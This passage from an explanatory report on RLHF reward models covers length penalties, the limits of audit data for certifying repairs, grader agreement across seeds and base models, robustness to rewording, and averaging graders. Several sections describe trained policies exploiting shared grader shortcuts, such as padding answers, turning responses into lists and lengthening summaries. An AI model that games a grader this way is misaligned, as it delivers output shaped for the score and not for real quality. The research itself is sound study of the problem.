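| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
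|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-question accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes in both. It is less clear how. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and the policy may have answered worse simply because it had less room to work out an answer. The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of how much the reward model relied on length. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models already penalise wordiness, so there may have been no preference for length to correct.

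A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The responses that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

### Why audit data cannot certify a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by what happens to the trained policy. Here, true reward means the quality that the designers want:

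| True reward | Other shortcut attributes stay the same | Another shortcut attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

They prove that no score computed only from audit data can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. They construct four cases that have the same audit data, reward model, repair, true reward and attributes, and differ only in the starting policy. Every audit score is therefore the same in all four, even if it uses the true reward, but training leads to a different outcome in each. The two rows of the example above show how the starting policy can change the outcome.

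The theorem assumes that RLHF reaches the best policy for its reward and penalty, and that the starting policy can vary while the audit data stay fixed. The four cases, which use normal distributions and linear rewards, show that audit scores can fail to distinguish the outcomes, but don't show that this is common. The theorem applies to both RM-Bench and the main accuracy score of RewardBench 2, so the gains from reweighting and SteerRM do not establish that a policy trained with the repaired rewards would be better.

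There is some evidence that audits mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published length correction. When they pooled responses to all prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses to a prompt depends on these comparisons, and for one reward model the correction lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 3.6 points.

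A second theorem states that the outcomes can be distinguished by training one policy with the original reward and another with the repaired reward, then measuring how the two differ in true reward and in the average of every other shortcut attribute. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which distinguish the outcomes by these same differences. The test is difficult in practice because someone must list the shortcut attributes and have a way to measure true quality.

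Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two starting policies from different model families, either through a short training run or by selecting the best of several responses. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, and checking whether the repair changed the overall scale of the rewards. Scale matters because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves all rankings unchanged but alters how far RLHF moves the policy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to certify a success. Twelve found that the policy's true reward improved, but did not measure the other attributes needed to rule out a contaminated success. Even a complete report could miss changes in attributes that were not on its list.

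## Whether graders trained on the same data give the same grades

A company that repairs its reward model usually has to retrain it, and it may also retrain whenever a better base model appears. If the new grader gives different grades, policies trained against it will behave differently too. A grader can be consistent in some ways and not in others. It may give the same verdicts after being retrained from another random seed or base model, keep its verdict when someone rewords the answers without changing their content, or be as reliable on answers optimised to score well as on ordinary ones. For example, a grader that counts words would give the same grades after every training run, but a policy could raise its scores by padding its answers.

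### What agreement between graders measures

Suppose one grader judges only by correctness and another only by length. They give the same verdict exactly when the correct answer is also the longer one. If 50 of every 1,000 pairs are conflict pairs, in which the correct answer is shorter, the graders agree 95% of the time. If length is unrelated to correctness, they agree 50% of the time.

Graders with the same criterion can agree less often than this. Suppose two graders judge by correctness, and each independently makes mistakes on 5% of pairs. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ of pairs.

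| Criteria of the two graders | Agreement on data like the training data | Agreement if attributes are unrelated | Agreement on conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and length | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Both correctness, with 5% mistakes | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Both length | 100% | 100% | 100% |

High agreement on held-out data is weak evidence that two graders use the same attribute, even after correcting for chance. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, is 0.90 for the graders with different criteria but 0.81 for the two that both judge by correctness.

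Agreement isn't evidence of correctness either. The two length graders agree on every pair, including the conflict pairs, where both are always wrong.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

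On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. If copies with 84% accuracy made independent mistakes, they would agree on only about 72% of examples, so the copies shared many of their mistakes. All 100 copies mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 examples, though the dataset's labels for some of those are arguably wrong.

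The researchers then used sentences that separate syntax from word overlap, like the earlier pair in which the lawyer and the judge change places. The table gives the copies' accuracy on five kinds of sentence where word overlap suggests the wrong answer:

| Kind of sentence | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
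| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A copy with 0% accuracy on swapped sentences always answers that one sentence implies the other. The best copy agrees with it on only 34% of these sentences, although the two score nearly the same on the standard test. On passive sentences, the copies agree almost completely because nearly all of them are wrong.

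McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many local minima, where no small change in the weights lowers the loss, and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later evidence for this from Juneja and colleagues. Grouping the 100 copies by their success on the word-overlap sentences gave essentially the same two groups as grouping them by the low-loss region their weights occupied.

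D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a task closer to grading. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. Each of the 100 models' scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. They then compared how similar each model scored "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between the difference in the two scores and the share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected this correlation, and a model's accuracy did little to predict it. The correlation is only a rough measure of reliance on gender, because it shows how closely the score differences follow employment statistics, not how large they are.

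Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs doesn't always mean models use different attributes. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and found that two copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. But the copies classified only about 26% of the unusual photographs correctly, and classifiers that are usually wrong can disagree by making different mistakes.

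### When seeds agree and when they split

The linear classifier with two attributes at different scales shows how a seed can matter. Let length have the value $r$ and correctness the value 1, and suppose that each weight starts at a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Gradient descent never changes $d=w_1-rw_2$, where $w_1$ is the weight on length and $w_2$ the weight on correctness. When the training loss reaches zero, the output on a conflict input is

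$$\frac{r^2-1+2rd}{r^2+1}.$$

The classifier relies on length if this quantity is positive and on correctness if it is negative. The seed affects the result only through $d$, whose standard deviation is $0.1\sqrt{1+r^2}$.

| Scale of length, $r$ | Runs that follow correctness | Chance that two runs agree on a conflict input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 26% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 99.9% |

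When the attributes are equally available, the starting weights determine which one the classifier relies on. Once length is clearly more available, nearly every run relies on length, so retraining with another seed would not reveal the problem. The results of Scimeca and colleagues, whose networks consistently relied on colour, fit the bottom of the table. BERT's results on swapped sentences look more like a case of nearly equal availability, though McCoy and colleagues did not measure how available word order and word overlap were. Teney and colleagues note that different starting weights don't always produce significantly different models, so their method explicitly rewards differences between models.

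A reward model's accuracy can be stable across seeds even if the model relies on style. Across five training runs of the Gemma 2 9B reward model from Wang and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons and 1.2 points on the Hard ones, where it averaged 42.4%. The runs may still have disagreed on individual comparisons. Two graders with 42.4% accuracy could agree on as little as 15.2% of comparisons if they were right on entirely different ones. But all five runs were clearly less accurate when style favored the wrong response, so averaging their scores would probably not remove the reliance on style.

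The researchers also trained other reward models using the training weights computed for this one. The weights reduced style bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that different models learn some of the same shortcuts from the preference data.

### Reward models with different pretraining seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much pretraining contributes to disagreement. They pretrained T5, a language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models per size and task. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

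The researchers sampled several summaries of the same text and checked how often two reward models gave their highest reward to the same one:

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 50% |
| 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 26.2% | 1.6% |

The figures for two summaries give an estimate of how strongly the graders' rewards were correlated. If two graders' rewards follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, they prefer the same one of two summaries with probability

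$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

This gives correlations of about 0.90 for graders with the same pretraining seed and 0.77 for those with different ones.

The rewards themselves give almost the same estimate of the correlation between graders. Choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average reward by 2.21 when measured by the grader that made the choice, by 1.96 (89% as much) when measured by other graders with the same pretraining seed, and by 1.68 (76%) when measured by graders with different seeds. Under the same normal model, if the graders' rewards are equally spread, these percentages should equal the correlations. With two summaries, they are almost the same (90% and 76%). Agreement on the best summary therefore seems to be lower with 64 summaries than with two mainly because there are more close competitors, not because the graders' criteria diverge further.

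During RLHF, however, the rank correlation between the graders' rewards fell as the policy changed, especially when the penalty for departing from the starting policy was weak. The correlation was also substantially lower between graders with different pretraining seeds.

### Effects of the base model

Changing the base model can shift grades in a predictable direction. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and computed the reward for every possible one-token answer. They then compared how highly words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", ranked against words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

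Reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked the relationship words higher. For a question about the worst thing, these differences reversed. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the underlying language models' probabilities for these words, even before instruction tuning.

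The ten reward models differed in more than their base models, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and training settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

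These results concern one-word answers to questions of value, where neither "love" nor "freedom" is correct. They do not show that graders built on Llama and Gemma would disagree about a mathematics answer. But where preference data provide little evidence about a question, the base model may partly determine the grade, and that could affect longer answers on moral or political subjects.

### Rewording the same answers

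A single grader can also give inconsistent grades. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the prompts and responses in RewardBench, a standard benchmark, in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and prompts designed to make a model ignore safety rules. It tested seven reward models that output a score and three that generate a verdict on two responses, and all ten were less accurate after the changes.

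In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct response always put the final answer in a box, and the wrong response always put it under a heading. A grader could therefore pick the correct response by its format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one grader's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The accuracy of a grader that used only the format would have fallen to zero, so this one must also have used something else.

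Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an original text and its paraphrase. The table compares it with a standard reward model, averaging over all the changes that apply to each category:

| Category | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
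| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The extra training reduced the accuracy drop on changed text in every category, partly by lowering accuracy on the original text. On safety, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on both the original and the changed text, though the gap between them was smaller. Most of the improvement was on changes other than paraphrasing. For paraphrases alone, the drop barely changed on difficult chat (from 6.6 to 6.4 points) and grew slightly on reasoning (from 4.9 to 5.5).

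A drop in accuracy can understate how many verdicts changed, because some changes correct earlier mistakes. Paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy on chat by 5 points, from 93.6% to about 88.6%. At least 5% of its verdicts must have changed, and as many as 17.8% could have if the paraphrases corrected every original mistake and introduced new ones elsewhere. Some changes may also have been justified, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have altered the content.

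### Optimised answers and averaged graders

If graders make different mistakes, averaging their rewards should make it harder for a policy to exploit any one of them. Let grader $i$ give a response the reward $r_i=q+b+e_i$, where $q$ is its true quality, $b$ is an error that all the graders share and $e_i$ is the grader's own independent error. The average over $K$ graders is

$$\bar r=q+b+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e_i.$$

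Averaging divides the variance of the independent errors by $K$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. If each grader's rewards have a variance of 1, the independent errors have a variance of $1-\rho$. With the correlations estimated above, averaging five graders with different pretraining seeds reduces this variance from 0.23 to about 0.05, while averaging five that share a pretraining seed reduces it from 0.10 to 0.02. Averaging therefore removes more error when the pretraining seeds differ.

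Eisenstein and colleagues found this advantage in practice. They trained chat assistants with RLHF and evaluated them with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. The table gives the average reward from this evaluator when the graders used in training had 220 million parameters:

| Grader used in training | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 1.43 | −0.35 |
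| Average of five, same pretraining seed | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five, different pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.22 |

With the stronger penalty, the policy stayed close to its starting point, and averaging the five graders made little difference. With the weaker penalty, the policy trained on one grader scored much worse with the evaluator, but averaging five graders with different pretraining seeds prevented most of this decline. The decline did not occur at either penalty when the graders had 3 billion parameters.

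Averaging the graders' scores did not prevent changes that all the graders rewarded. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were formatted as lists, but roughly half of the responses were lists after a policy was trained on the average score of five graders. In the summarisation task, responses became about twice as long, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for factual consistency, its summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between graders can't correct such errors, because the graders agree. The researchers suggest that optimisation moves responses so far from the training data that all the graders extrapolate in the same wrong way.

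The evaluator may have the same problem because it was trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data, to compare the responses. By this measure, more of the policies got worse as they moved further from their starting point, so the trained evaluator had probably overestimated some of them.

PaLM 2 was a prompted grader, but the results on seeds, base models and averaging come from trained graders. A company that uses a prompted grader has no preference training to repeat with another seed, but changing the underlying model could still change the grades. Eisenstein and colleagues asked PaLM 2 about each pair in both orders and took a majority vote over repeated answers. This reduces errors from position and random sampling, but if PaLM 2 was biased toward longer summaries, that bias would affect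 every vote.
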